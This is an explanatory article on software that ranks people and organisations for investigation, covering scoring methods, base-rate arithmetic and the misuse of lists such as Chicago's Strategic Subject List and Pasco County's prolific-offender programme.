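# Misuse of tools that rank people and organisations for investigation, and the safeguards proposed against it

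## What are candidate-prioritisation tools, and what counts as misusing them?

A candidate-prioritisation tool is software that scores people or organisations and ranks them for investigation. Police forces, tax and benefit offices, banks and auditors use such tools because they receive more reports, claims and transactions than their staff can read. The tool produces a candidate list, with the most likely suspects at the top. An official with a private grudge, or a government that wants to find its critics, could also use such a list.

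Suppose a tax office receives 10,000 tips a year about hidden income, of which 100 are true, and has enough inspectors to investigate 100. It can choose tips at random, let experienced inspectors pick, or have software score every tip and start with the highest scores. The base rate, the proportion of the searched population that has the property sought, is 1%, so a random draw of 100 would find about one evader. If the software's top 100 contains 20 evaders, its precision, the share of flagged candidates who have the property, is 20%. The inspectors would then find about twenty times as many evaders as with a random draw, but they would also investigate 80 people who did nothing wrong and miss 80 evaders.

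One in five is a realistic figure. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) found that 20% of the claims it checked in its Targeted Case Review in 2024-25 were incorrect, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025).

### From data to action

Most of these tools take a set of records, score each one by how strongly it matches what an office is looking for, and rank the records by score. People then review the ranked list before the office acts. The Metropolitan Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment for VAWG 100 project* (2023) describes one such tool, London's V100 programme, in unusual detail. V100 uses a year of crime reports in which victims or witnesses repeatedly named an adult as a suspect in violence against women and girls. To score each suspect, the software adds up the days in prison that sentencing guidelines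 recommend as a starting point for each alleged offence. The police say this involves no artificial intelligence.

The programme ranked about 35,000 suspects this way each month, and only the top 100 went forward. Officers check each of these names for duplicates and data errors, local intelligence teams write profiles, and a meeting assigns an average of about 15 cases to investigators. Allegations without a conviction are enough to put a man on the list. By June 2026, analysts were running almost 60,000 people through the system every month, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met cuts harm against women by London’s most dangerous men*.

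The V100 list has a fixed length. Other tools use a threshold, a score above which a candidate is flagged. Grother, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a face-recognition search that returns eight candidates, with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. An agency that reviews up to eight candidates looks at all of them, while one with a threshold of 3.0 looks only at the first and never sees the second, which scored 2.998. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) uses a threshold of zero for "investigation", where a person compares the candidates, and a higher one for "identification", where the system can settle the match alone. A candidate on an investigation list is only an investigative lead, which may start an inquiry but does not by itself justify a stop or an arrest.

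Thresholds can flag many innocent people when the base rate is low. If a tax office's tool flags 90 of the 100 evaders and 5% of the 9,900 honest taxpayers, it wrongly flags 495 people. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are evaders, is about 15%.

DWP uses a threshold to screen requests for advances, the early payments that support new claimants until their first Universal Credit payment arrives. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* record, the model estimates the probability of fraud from the claim data, and high-risk requests go to an employee, who decides. The employee sees no score, receives a mixture of high-risk and control cases, and does not know that the model sent the request, which should keep the model's assessment from influencing the decision. The fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), calls precision the "true discovery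 rate" and reports that the model was 2.9 times more effective than a random sample at finding fraudulent requests. The precision itself depends on the base rate of fraud, and would be 2.9% if the base rate were 1% but 58% if it were 20%.

### Who and what gets ranked

The best-known lists rank people by their risk of violence. The National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the proceedings of a US workshop, defines person-based predictive policing as the use of data to predict who is more likely to be involved in future crime, as a perpetrator or a victim. Chicago's list included both groups, and Los Angeles gave people points for past offences, gang ties and contacts with the police. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, describes a second DWP tool that scores every housing benefit recipient on the accuracy of their award.

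These tools also rank organisations. Tax authorities and researchers look for companies that evade tax, and *TED* (2026) sorts their methods into three groups: expert rules that screen for abnormal financial figures, models that learn from a company's own features, and network methods that examine its dealings with other companies. Network methods suit finding shell companies, which have no real business and exist to hold or pass on money, because such a company may look unremarkable until someone sees who trades with it.

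Banks face the same problem with accounts. *Network Embedding Analysis for Anti-Money Laundering Detection* (2025) models more than a million anonymised accounts at Rabobank, a Dutch bank, as a network of payments. Earlier work had picked out suspicious cycles, in which money travels through several accounts and returns to its start. The new analysis narrowed these to a small subset of concentrated groups. A review of the field, *Network Analytics for Anti-Money Laundering* (2024), argues that limited resources call for prioritised predictions of this sort. In its own experiments, however, one method that scored transactions by how unusual they were did so badly that investigators would have done better to start with the transactions it ranked least suspicious. The review also found no paper in its sample that built the consequences of a wrong flag into its method.

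In public procurement, the European Commission runs Arachne+. The Commission's *What is ARACHNE?* describes it as a tool for finding the riskier projects, beneficiaries, contracts and contractors in EU spending. From 2028, member states will have to supply it with data. A Commission report on the older Arachne, published by the Council of the EU, stresses that the tool does not assess the individual conduct of people who receive funds. This limits what the score means, though the owner of a small contractor may see little difference between having the company flagged as risky and being flagged personally.

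### Two senses of dual use

Writers often call these tools "dual-use", a term with two meanings. In EU export control, it covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. A face-matching system that finds passport fraudsters at an airport and enemy fighters at a checkpoint would qualify. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023), a survey of language-technology researchers, uses the term for the malicious reuse of work developed without harmful intent. A benefit-fraud model that officials turn on political opponents is dual-use in this second sense, even if it has no military application.

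### Five things that people call misuse

The word "misuse" covers at least five different situations, and a safeguard that works in one may do nothing in another. Invented examples involving the tax office can illustrate each one.

Error in proper use occurs when the right staff use a tool for its stated purpose and get a wrong result. For example, a baker's former business partner might send in three false tips that raise the baker's score, and an inspector then goes through the accounts when there is nothing to find. The data protection officer of the Metropolitan Police considered this kind of error the most significant data-protection risk of the V100 list, and gave the example of malicious accusations in an acrimonious divorce. Errors can also affect some groups more than others. DWP found that its model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but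 the older group's referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. DWP decided to retrain the model.

Now suppose the tips are true and the ranking is right. The office works down the list, which consists mostly of takeaways and market traders, because neighbours report them and their tills are easy to check. Several of these businesses close. Nobody reports the richer evaders, so they carry on. The harm comes from using the tool as intended, and better accuracy would not remove it. The DWP figures contain a milder case. The model referred non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals, and the referrals were about equally likely to be correct for both groups. The share of requests that were checked and then approved was therefore still more than twice as high for non-UK nationals. DWP puts the median delay for approved requests at one day, so the burden on each person was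 usually small.

Function creep happens gradually. A tax office might let the housing department see its scores to save duplicate checks. A year later the licensing board asks for the same access, and then a public bank does. Eventually a high score can lead to someone being refused a flat, though nobody ever decided that it should. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term and none had analysed it. He defines it plainly as the expansion of a system or technology beyond its original purposes, and formally as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". On this account, people use the term to object that a series of small extensions has become a change of kind, and to call for the debate that nobody held.

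Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, replies that creep is how such systems normally work. A system that controls entry to a company's grounds can later record attendance, and then check for face masks, because its makers built it to be adaptable. If Kornweitz is right, a tool's stated purpose describes its first use but is little help in predicting later ones. The V100 programme gives some support to both views. The Metropolitan Police wanted a marker on the Police National Computer to alert any officer who met a man on the list, and then learned that at least one local council could read the computer's records. The force anticipated creep, fearing that a council might refuse such a man housing, and reworded the marker so that it did not mention the allegations or call him a suspect. By September 2025 the force was also considering whether to share some data with outside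 organisations, and its data protection officer asked for an evaluation of the existing programme first.

Insider misuse is the simplest of the five kinds. Someone with authorised access uses the tool without a valid reason, as when an inspector looks up a former wife's new partner. A supervisor has some chance of noticing if an audit log records who searched for what and when.

Repurposing is a deliberate decision to point an existing tool, method or dataset at a new target. For example, a new government could tell the tax office to keep its software but train it on known donors to an opposition party instead of known tax evaders. A company that bought the software's supplier could do something similar with the customers' data. An audit log would not help, because every search would be authorised, and the better the tool worked, the more harm it would do. Datasets can also pass to new users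 without a change of government. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed a finding by the news site 404 Media that US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

The definition of dual use that Kaffee and colleagues propose also fits poorly when a state repurposes a tool. They base the definition on "violence", which they distinguish from "sanction", meaning harm that those in power regard as justified, such as a penalty for breaking a regulation. A government that outlaws the opposition party before ranking its donors turns violence against those donors into sanction.

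### The dispute over the word

On a narrow reading, misuse means departing from a tool's stated purpose, which covers function creep, insider misuse and repurposing. Some critics reject the assumption that the stated purpose is harmless. Kaffee and colleagues exclude tools that predict reoffending from their definition of dual use because they consider the primary use already harmful. Andrew Ferguson concluded at the National Academies workshop that person-based predictive policing "failed in design" as well as in practice. The British campaign group Big Brother Watch, in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, objects to the benefits model as biased profiling of around a million people a year. DWP told Parliament that in three years staff had rejected about 7,000 requests flagged by the model, which saved less than £5 million, a modest return on that profiling.

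A subtler criticism is that the category of "risky person" starts as a political priority, which the score turns into a group of named targets whether or not it predicts anything. Jansen (2024) makes this argument in *The Practice of Predictive Identification*, drawing on twelve interviews with police practitioners in the Netherlands and the UK. A Dutch officer described turning a political worry about young men open to recruitment by drug criminals into hard criteria such as age and past arrests. The officer said that people just below the cut-off had as many problems as those above it, but the team refused to make exceptions because the criteria were the legal justification for putting anyone on the list.

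Defenders answer that investigators have always ranked people. Scott Mourtgos of the Salt Lake City police asked the National Academies workshop whether the public would prefer predictions made "in people's heads" or a system whose formula and data others can examine. A British detective superintendent told Jansen that the police had long managed offenders with a risk matrix and were only trying to make it more accurate. There is also evidence that formulas can choose better than people. In Philadelphia, Jerry Ratcliffe and George Kikuchi asked officers and analysts to name the people in their districts at highest risk of committing violence, and an algorithm clearly outperformed both groups. The Metropolitan Police report that men targeted by the V100 programme later committed 54% less harmful offending than predicted. That figure depends on how accurate the prediction was, especially for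 men who entered the list after an exceptionally bad year.

These results count against the view that ranking by formula is worse than ranking by experience. They do not settle what police may do to a person because of a rank, which is the critics' main complaint. The comparison with human judgment also leaves out that a database can hold 60,000 suspects, far more than anyone can keep in mind. The database and its scoring formula are also easy to hand over, unlike an officer's hunches, and function creep and repurposing both depend on that.

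## How does such a tool rank people, and why can the same method serve other ends?

Any tool that ranks people must turn each person's record into a number. Some offices add up points from a checklist, while others fit a statistical model or compare photographs. Most of these methods are simple enough to work through with small numbers, which makes it easier to see why a tool picks out some people and not others.

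### Point scores

A point score is a weighted checklist. Its designers decide which facts count and how much each is worth, and the software adds up the points. From 2011 to 2018 the Los Angeles police used one in Operation LASER, a programme against gun violence. According to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), analysts in each police area chose people from arrest reports, investigation reports and the cards that officers fill in after a stop. Under the original formula each person received:

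- 5 points for being a gang member
- 5 points for being on parole or probation
- 5 points for any prior arrest with a handgun
- 5 points for any violent crime on their record
- 1 point for every "quality police contact" in the last two years

The 12 people with the highest totals went on the area's list of "chronic offenders". The standard bulletin about each person included a warning that being on the list did not justify a stop.

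Sarah Brayne, a sociologist who did fieldwork in the department, told the National Academies workshop that the police added the last item on the checklist, a point for each police contact, because the original formula had put too many people on the list. The department then instructed officers to find, stop and interview the people in the bulletins. Each stop raised a person's score, which made another stop more likely.

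Suppose Ray and Joe are both on parole for a violent crime, which gives each of them 10 points. Police have stopped Ray four times in the past two years and Joe three times, so Ray has 14 points, Joe has 13, and Ray gets the last open place on the list. Officers now stop Ray once a month and Joe once every four months. Two years later, the old stops no longer count. Ray has 24 new stops, which count for more than the four five-point items put together, and a total of 34 points. Joe has 6 new stops and a total of 16. The gap has grown from 1 point to 18, although neither man has committed another offence.

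This arithmetic assumes that every stop counts, as Brayne describes. Police staff, however, told the Office of the Inspector General that a "quality" contact was one where the officer's card described an incident involving a gun. None of the department's documents defined the term. If the staff were right, most of Ray's stops would add nothing to his score, and the feedback loop would be much weaker. Some feedback would remain, because police who search one man 24 times and another man 6 times are more likely to find the first man's gun.

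The scores suggest that the loop had a small effect on most people and possibly a large one on a few. Of the 637 people in the database, 255 had itemised scores. Most of these had fewer than five contact points and nearly 10% had none, but several had between 20 and 45. The totals cannot show whether the stops that produced these points came before or after a person was listed. The department later proposed to drop both gang membership and contacts from the formula.

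A 2017 change to the formula created a second way to get a high score. Analysts began to give 5 points for each violent-crime arrest in the last two years and for each incident involving a gun, whereas the old formula had given 5 points only once. Recorded totals ranged from 0 to 101. Because an arrest is also a police decision, part of the score still measured what the police had done.

John Hollywood of the research organisation RAND told the National Academies workshop that it was debatable whether point scoring of this kind was a true prediction technology. The method can be misused either way. Someone who wanted a list of troublesome trade unionists could give 5 points for holding union office, 5 for having organised a strike and 1 for each meeting attended. The points would be added up in the same way, and the same feedback loop would arise if informers paid more attention to the people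 at the top of the list and so reported more of the meetings they attended.

### Regression on past records

In a regression, the weights are calculated from past cases. A tax office might start with a table of 1,000 finished audits, with one row for each business. Some columns describe the business, for example whether it is paid mostly in cash and whether it filed late. The last column, the label, records whether inspectors found unpaid tax. The software calculates the weights that best reproduce the last column from the others.

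Suppose it arrives at this formula:

score = −4 + 2 (if mostly cash) + 1.5 (if filed late)

A standard conversion, 1 / (1 + e^−score), turns the score into a probability. A cash business that filed late scores −0.5, which gives 38%. A business with neither feature scores −4, which gives about 2%. The office applies the formula to every business it has not audited and audits those with the highest probabilities first. Chicago's police used a regression on records of who had been arrested with whom, and the label was whether a person became a homicide victim.

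The label is the weak point, because an office knows the answer only for the businesses it has checked. Suppose an office oversees 200 takeaways and 200 consultancies. Inspectors audit 100 of the takeaways and find 10 evaders, then audit 10 of the consultancies and find 1. In both trades, 10% of the audited businesses were evaders. But if the analyst treats every unaudited business as honest, the table shows evasion in 5% of takeaways and 0.5% of consultancies, and the regression will rank takeaways as ten times riskier. Inspectors will then audit more takeaways. This is the same loop as in LASER, but it is harder to spot because nobody wrote "5 points for being a takeaway".

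An official who wants to turn such a tool on the opposition's donors, as in the earlier example, only has to replace the last column with a record of who gave money. The program will then estimate new weights. The official needs a few hundred known donors but does not need to know what they have in common.

### Similarity search

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a long list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. To identify a stranger, it compares the list for the new picture, called the "probe", with the list for every picture in a database and puts the closest matches first.

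The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software used to search Britain's Police National Database. With no minimum similarity score, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people whose photographs were among about 180,000 reference images. The photographs were mostly good and clear, so searches using blurred frames from security cameras would probably be less accurate.

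A search for someone who is not in the database is more troublesome. With no threshold, the software still returns a full list of candidates, all of them wrong. A threshold of 0.9 removed every false match in the test, but the software then found only 91.9% of the people who were in the database. At 0.8, searches with pictures of white people produced a false match 0.04% of the time, compared with 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people overall, rising to 9.9% for Black women.

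The laboratory points out that a false match can harm someone in the database who looks like the unknown person in the probe picture and so appears on a candidate list. It does not harm the unknown person. The people at risk are therefore those whose pictures the police have stored, and the risk they face depends on the probe picture. An officer can use the same software with the same settings to search for a burglar or for a woman at a demonstration.

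### Spreading suspicion from a seed set

Network methods start from a seed set of known cases and score everyone else by their connections to it. Göschlberger and Deliu (2022), in *BiRank vs PageRank*, describe a trial at Austria's finance ministry, which wanted to choose companies for tax audits. They used 30 years of public company register entries to link each company to its managing directors, with a stronger link for a longer time in the job. They then compared two algorithms. PageRank, originally designed to rank websites, ran on a network of companies that had shared a director. BiRank ran on a network of both companies and directors.

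An invented example shows how the points spread. Ana runs a garage and a bakery. Ben runs the same bakery and a café. Carla runs the café and a printing firm, and Dev is the printing firm's other director. The seeds start with 80 points between them. Whoever receives points keeps them and also passes on new points worth half that amount, split equally among all direct connections.

Tax inspectors have caught the garage cheating, so the garage is the seed and starts with all 80 points. It passes 40 to Ana, its only director. Ana passes on 20, of which 10 go to the bakery and 10 back to the garage. The bakery passes on 5, half to Ana and half to Ben. The amounts shrink at every step, and the software stops when they are too small to matter.

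Now someone replaces only the seed set. The new seeds are Carla and Dev, who belong to a legal tenants' association and start with 40 points each. Carla passes 10 to the café and 10 to the printing firm, and Dev passes 20 to the printing firm. The table gives the final scores for both runs.

| | Seed: the garage, a known fraud | Seeds: Carla and Dev, association members |
|---|---|---|
| Garage | 92.4 | 0.1 |
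| Bakery | 13.3 | 1.0 |
| Café | 1.0 | 14.2 |
| Printing firm | 0.1 | 38.0 |
| Ana | 49.5 | 0.3 |
| Ben | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Carla | 0.3 | 53.1 |
| Dev | 0.0 | 49.5 |

The order of the companies is reversed in the second run. After the first run, an investigator would visit Ana and then the bakery. In the second, the highest-scoring person outside the seed set is Ben, who never joined the association and only runs a café with someone who did.

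This method only works if people who have the property tend to know one another. Fraud does seem to cluster in this way. Among the Austrian companies whose status the ministry knew, about 4% were marked for fraud or non-compliance. Among the 20,000 that BiRank ranked highest, 16.4% were, and those 20,000 included 83.4% of all the marked companies. Göschlberger and Deliu hid each company's own record when they scored it, so the score reflects only its connections. But the marks came partly from audits and partly from the ministry's existing statistical models, so the new ranking may to some extent reproduce those models' results.

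*Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance* (2020) applies BiRank to a network of insurance claims and the parties to them, using known fraudulent claims as the seeds. A second model combines the network score with facts about the claim itself, so the claim is judged partly on its own contents. *Networked Markets, Fragmented Data* (2025) relies more on the connections. Its method first predicts which bank transactions look like money laundering, then turns the predictions into scores for accounts and spreads these through the network to catch accounts that the first step rated as low-risk. Because the scores start from predictions, an innocent customer could come under suspicion through a connection to someone who has not been proved guilty.

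Political and religious ties cluster too, since people join associations through friends. An investigator may not even need seeds to exploit this. *Using Metadata to Find Paul Revere* (Healy, 2013) is a mock report by a British analyst in 1772 who has only the membership lists of seven organisations in and around Boston, with 254 names. The analyst multiplies the table of members by a flipped copy of itself to get the number of groups each pair of people share, then counts how many of the shortest paths between other people run through each person. Paul Revere, the silversmith who later rode out to warn of approaching British troops, comes first with 3,839, and the next man has 2,185.

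Healy's *Following up on Paul Revere* (2013) cautions that the exercise was neither serious history nor serious network analysis. It was also easier than it looks, because Healy knew whom the analyst ought to find and the seven lists came from a historian's research on the revolutionaries. One of those lists was of London's enemies, so most of the selection had taken place before the calculation began. The same calculation on membership lists from choirs and churches would have identified a well-connected churchgoer.

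### Ranking without known cases

Anomaly detection also works without known cases. The software learns what is normal in a set of records and ranks each record by how far it is from normal. Suppose cafés in a city take 40% of their income in cash on average, and the standard deviation, the usual spread around that figure, is 10 percentage points. A café that takes 75% in cash is 3.5 standard deviations above the average and goes near the top of the list. Its owner may be hiding income, or may run a stall at a market where there is no phone signal for card payments.

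The main attraction of this method is that an office can use it even if it has never caught anyone. The drawback is that unusual behaviour is not necessarily wrongdoing, and clever offenders try to look ordinary. When officials apply the method to people's movements or reading habits, it will find people with unusual lives, including members of small minorities, even if nobody meant to look for them.

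Language models can rank text that isn't arranged in a table, such as letters and case files. An office writes an instruction in ordinary words, for example to rate from 0 to 10 how specific and checkable a tip about hidden income is. The software sends the model this instruction with each tip, then sorts the tips by rating. It can instead show the model two tips at a time, ask which is stronger, and build the order from the answers. The office still has to check a sample of tips to learn how good the ranking is, because a rating of 8 does not mean an 80% chance that the tip is true.

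With a language model, the instruction replaces the label and the seeds. To rank the letters by how hostile their writers are to the government, someone only has to rewrite one sentence. The same change requires hundreds of past cases with a regression and at least a few names with the network method.

### What happens when the search widens

A tool can become unreliable when it is used on more people, even if the user's intentions are honest. Suppose a tool detects 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. A fraud unit runs it on 2,000 companies that inspectors already have some reason to doubt, 200 of which are fraudulent. The tool flags 160 of the 200 fraudulent companies and 18 of the 1,800 honest ones. Its precision, the share of flagged companies that are fraudulent, is 160 out of 178, or about 90%.

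The results are so good that the unit decides to run the tool on everyone. Suppose the whole population is 1,000,000 people and also contains 200 real cases. The tool again finds 160 of them, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,800 people, or 9,998. Precision falls to 1.6%, even though the tool has not changed.

The general rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, uses the base rate b, the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f:

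precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

To regain 90% precision in the large population, the unit would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.002%, more than 500 times lower than before.

A supplier could still describe the result favourably by saying that a flagged case in the large population is about 79 times as likely to be real as one drawn at random, compared with 9 times in the small pool. Those figures are correct, but a buyer who hears only them will not learn that 98 out of every 100 people flagged in the large population are innocent. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens after people are flagged. A quick second check of 10,158 files might be worthwhile, but 10,158 dawn raids would be disastrous.

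By the same formula, a tool with the same two error rates will be more precise at finding supporters of an opposition party than at finding fraudsters or terrorists, because supporters are much more common. If they make up 30% of the population, 97% of the people it flags will be supporters.

| Population searched | Real cases | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 doubtful companies | 200 | 160 | 18 | 90% |
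| 1,000,000 people, rare property | 200 | 160 | 9,998 | 1.6% |
| 1,000,000 people, common property | 300,000 | 240,000 | 7,000 | 97% |

Critics of mass screening often raise the base-rate problem, which is that a search for something rare can flag more people wrongly than correctly. This is less of an obstacle when the thing sought is widespread. It also does little to deter a government that wants to frighten people and does not mind some mistakes.

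Real tools show the same decline in a milder form. In the Austrian trial, 35% of the top 100 companies on the PageRank list had a mark for fraud or non-compliance, but only 10.8% of the top 20,000 did. BiRank's share started lower, at 23%, and fell more slowly. An office that works from the top of a ranked list can therefore do better than the threshold calculation suggests, if it keeps the list short.

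NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* explains that for most face search algorithms, the chance of a false match grows roughly in proportion to the size of the database. If two strangers' faces match by mistake once in 10 million comparisons, a search of 180,000 pictures returns a false match 1.8% of the time, and a search of 18 million pictures does so 83% of the time. Some algorithms adjust their scores so that the size of the database makes no difference.

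Adding more data about each person can do as much damage as adding more people. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that checks everyone against 1,000 suspicious attributes, such as having been near the scene of a crime, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute, and so matches 5 on average. In a city of a million, the system would flag about 226 innocent people. The chance of an innocent person matching 15 particular attributes is only about 3 in 10^35, but the system counts any 15 of the 1,000.

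Pollanen's own example weakens his conclusion that beyond a certain scale neither a higher threshold nor a better algorithm can prevent failure. Raising the threshold from 15 to 20 cuts the expected number of false flags in the city from 226 to less than one. The system then also misses real offenders with 15 to 19 matches, but Pollanen does not analyse the detection of real offenders. His argument is stronger for a system whose threshold stays fixed while its data grow. With 100 attributes, a 1% chance of matching each and a threshold of 5, an innocent person starts with one match on average. If the number of attributes grows by half every year, the average innocent person reaches the threshold after about four years.

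The model also explains why innocent people in heavily policed districts are flagged so often. Pollanen compares two neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people, where anyone who matches at least 3 of 100 attributes is flagged. The chance of matching each attribute is 0.5% in the first neighbourhood and 2% in the second, where more surveillance has recorded more about the residents. The first gets about 1,400 false flags and the second about 32,300, so a fourfold rise in the chance of each match produces more than twenty times as many false flags. A score that counts police contacts, as LASER's did, would be open to the same effect.

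### Where the purpose lies

PageRank has been used to rank websites and companies, and the related method BiRank has been used to rank companies and insurance claims. The core of the Austrian program is a loop of fewer than ten lines that takes the list of known risks as a separate input and doesn't mention tax. An auditor who read only the code couldn't tell whether an office was using it to find fraudsters or tenants' associations.

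People set the tool's purpose through the choices they make around the algorithm. They decide what the label means or which names go into the seed set, which data to collect, which population to search, and what to do with the list. LASER's list began as a way to find violent offenders and remove them from an area, but later material about the programme suggested sending them a letter or telling them about support services, so a person with 34 points could receive either response.

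The choice of algorithm affects how many mistakes a tool makes and limits what it can be used for. Software trained to compare faces, for example, cannot read company accounts. Point scores partly reveal a tool's purpose, because the criteria are part of the formula and anyone who sees it can tell what the designers were looking for. To learn the purpose of a tool that uses another method, an overseer needs to see the inputs and know what happens to the people at the top of the list.

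## What happened to lists that were used beyond their stated purpose?

Outsiders rarely learn what happens to the people at the top of a list, but they did in three cases. An inspector general reviewed Chicago's list of people likely to be involved in shootings, families sued over a list of "prolific offenders" in Pasco County, Florida, and a regulator investigated the Dutch tax office's register of suspected fraudsters.

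### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2012 the Chicago police began using a series of risk models that researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology had built for them. The models were meant to predict who would become a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) puts the federal grants for this work at $3.8 million. The first five versions were called the Strategic Subject List, or "heat list" in the press, and the sixth was called the Crime and Victimization Risk Model.

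For the first version of the list, the police ran the regression on arrest records mentioned earlier and put the 426 people with the highest scores on a spreadsheet. Hollywood, who helped RAND evaluate the list, told the National Academies workshop that these people were about 500 times as likely as the average Chicagoan to become homicide victims. Over the next year, the city had 405 homicide victims, 3 of whom were on the list.

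Those figures are hard to reconcile. In a city of about 2.7 million, a risk 500 times the average would mean roughly 32 deaths a year among 426 people. Three deaths is about 47 times the average rate, which is still very high, but more than 99% of the people on the list were not killed, and the list missed more than 99% of the victims. The idea behind the model had some support, since about a fifth of the victims (85 people) had a co-arrest link to another victim. But at least 82 of those 85 were not on the list.

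The police passed the names to district commanders, who were supposed to arrange some preventive step. In *Predictions Put Into Practice* (2016), Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood tested whether this helped, without random assignment. Their main result, quoted in mathbabe's *Chicago’s “Heat List” predicts arrests, doesn’t protect people or deter crime* (2016), is that people on the list were no more or less likely than a comparison group to become victims of a homicide or shooting. This result concerns what the police did with the names. Hollywood told the workshop that commanders had received very little guidance. Some officers tried to contact everyone on the list, while others stopped listed people if they happened to see them in the street, and nobody updated the spreadsheet all year.

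Later versions covered far more people. The police scored everyone they had arrested in the previous four years, even if the arrest had nothing to do with violence, and by July 2018 they had scored 399,412 people. Victims without an arrest record had no identification number in the police's files, so they got no score. The inspector general pointed out that the model could therefore include a driver arrested for speeding but leave out someone with a gunshot wound.

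The scores also gained more uses. In the Custom Notification Program, officers visited people at high risk, sometimes with social workers, to put them in touch with support services. Several members of the department, including a bureau chief and some district commanders, told the inspector general that the models were only for this program. But the department's written orders also described using them in its strategy against gangs and in a scheme in which police and prosecutors chose repeat offenders for "enhanced prosecution". In that scheme, a score was one of ten criteria that district commanders could consider. From March 2015, officers also referred to the scores in arrest reports, and sometimes noted that the person arrested had none.

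Even the visits could do harm. A score could lead to a visit offering help, but under the order that governed the visits, having received a notification could lead to harsher charges after a later arrest.

Part of this apparent function creep was in writing all along. Any commander could read the orders on prosecution and gangs, but senior people still believed the scores had a single, mostly helpful purpose.

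Any sworn officer could look up scores on an internal dashboard, and nobody monitored who did so or why. The Cook County sheriff had been receiving the scores under a signed agreement since July 2015, although senior technical staff assured the inspector general that no outside agency had them. The police superintendent's e-mail briefings to the mayor's office sometimes noted whether the victim or offender in a shooting had a score, and the records that police sent to prosecutors sometimes included defendants' scores. Any agency with access to arrest reports could also see the scores. Some uses were benign, such as the sheriff's voluntary programme of conflict resolution and anger management for people in custody. But staff at the outside agencies said that nobody had given them any guidelines.

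Many of the people who saw the scores misunderstood them. One district commander estimated that about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, and a district intelligence officer said that everyone with a score was in a gang. The department's own data listed 16.3% as confirmed members, though that figure, unlike the commander's, does not include associates. Two commanders did not know of any formal training. The only training material for command staff dated from version 3 and described a variable that the model had dropped by version 5.

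According to Hollywood, the models were much better at finding potential victims than potential shooters because Chicago's police solve few violent crimes. A prosecutor who saw a high score next to a defendant's name was therefore probably seeing a sign that the defendant was in danger.

The scores were also out of date. Nobody recalculated them between August 2016 and January 2019, so a person who had stayed out of trouble kept the old score, and anyone whose first arrest came in that period had none. Some records showed people committing crimes after they had died. The models counted arrests even when a court had acquitted the person or prosecutors had brought no charge. RAND had evaluated version 1, but when it published the results, the police announced that they were already using version 5, which nobody had evaluated. In August 2019 the department still did not have a copy of the algorithm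 it had been using for years. It shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, a month after the federal grant ended.

It is hard to tell how many people the list harmed. The inspector general wrote that commanders "may have" used scores to choose people for enhanced prosecution, but did not count those who faced heavier charges. Nobody monitored how officers used the scores, so a count may be impossible. The advisory is strong evidence that the department lost control of its list, but it shows much less about what happened to any particular person on it.

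### Pasco County's "prolific offenders"

More evidence about individuals comes from Pasco County, where the sheriff's office began a programme of "intelligence-led policing" in 2011. Its software gave people points for arrests and for having been a suspect, and reduced the total with age and with time since the last arrest. The resulting list had about 1,000 names. The office's manual described these people as having "taken to a career of crime" and as unlikely to reform. According to Brayne, the programme was supposed to reduce bias by relying on objective data.

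Deputies then went to people's homes for "prolific offender checks". Wilson (2024) describes these checks in *Case Closed*, written for the Institute for Justice, the law firm that represented the families who sued. Many of the people on the list were under 18. Deputies looked for reasons to cite their families, such as long grass, missing house numbers, unvaccinated pets or tinted windows on parked cars. In FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*, Robert Jones, one of the plaintiffs, says deputies came to his home hundreds of times in a year. They arrested his juvenile son 16 times and Jones six times, once over long grass.

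A spokeswoman for the sheriff's office said in 2022 that the programme connected past offenders with resources and had reduced crime, according to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024). Documents from the lawsuit give a different impression. One deputy wrote in an e-mail that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison". Another deputy's annual performance review listed helping to get people evicted from 13 addresses as a top achievement, and a supervisor praised the work.

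These documents come from the plaintiffs' lawyers, who had a strong incentive to pick the worst ones. Hollywood's slides for the workshop mention a federally sponsored assessment which found that people on the list received a visit and a letter, and that further police action was low on average. Both accounts can be true, because if deputies visited 950 people once and the other 50 every week, the average would still be only about four visits per person a year.

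Four residents sued in March 2021. The office told the court in 2023 that it was phasing out the list, and in December 2024, on the eve of the trial, the sheriff settled and admitted three violations of the US Constitution. The checks had violated the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, because deputies did more than walk up to a door and knock, as any visitor may. The other two violations were interference with family relationships, which the First Amendment protects, and a breach of the right to due process under the Fourteenth. The sheriff promised never to resume the programme, and the federal court can enforce that promise. According to 101.5 Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff’s Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*, the $105,000 payment came from a risk fund of the Florida sheriffs' association.

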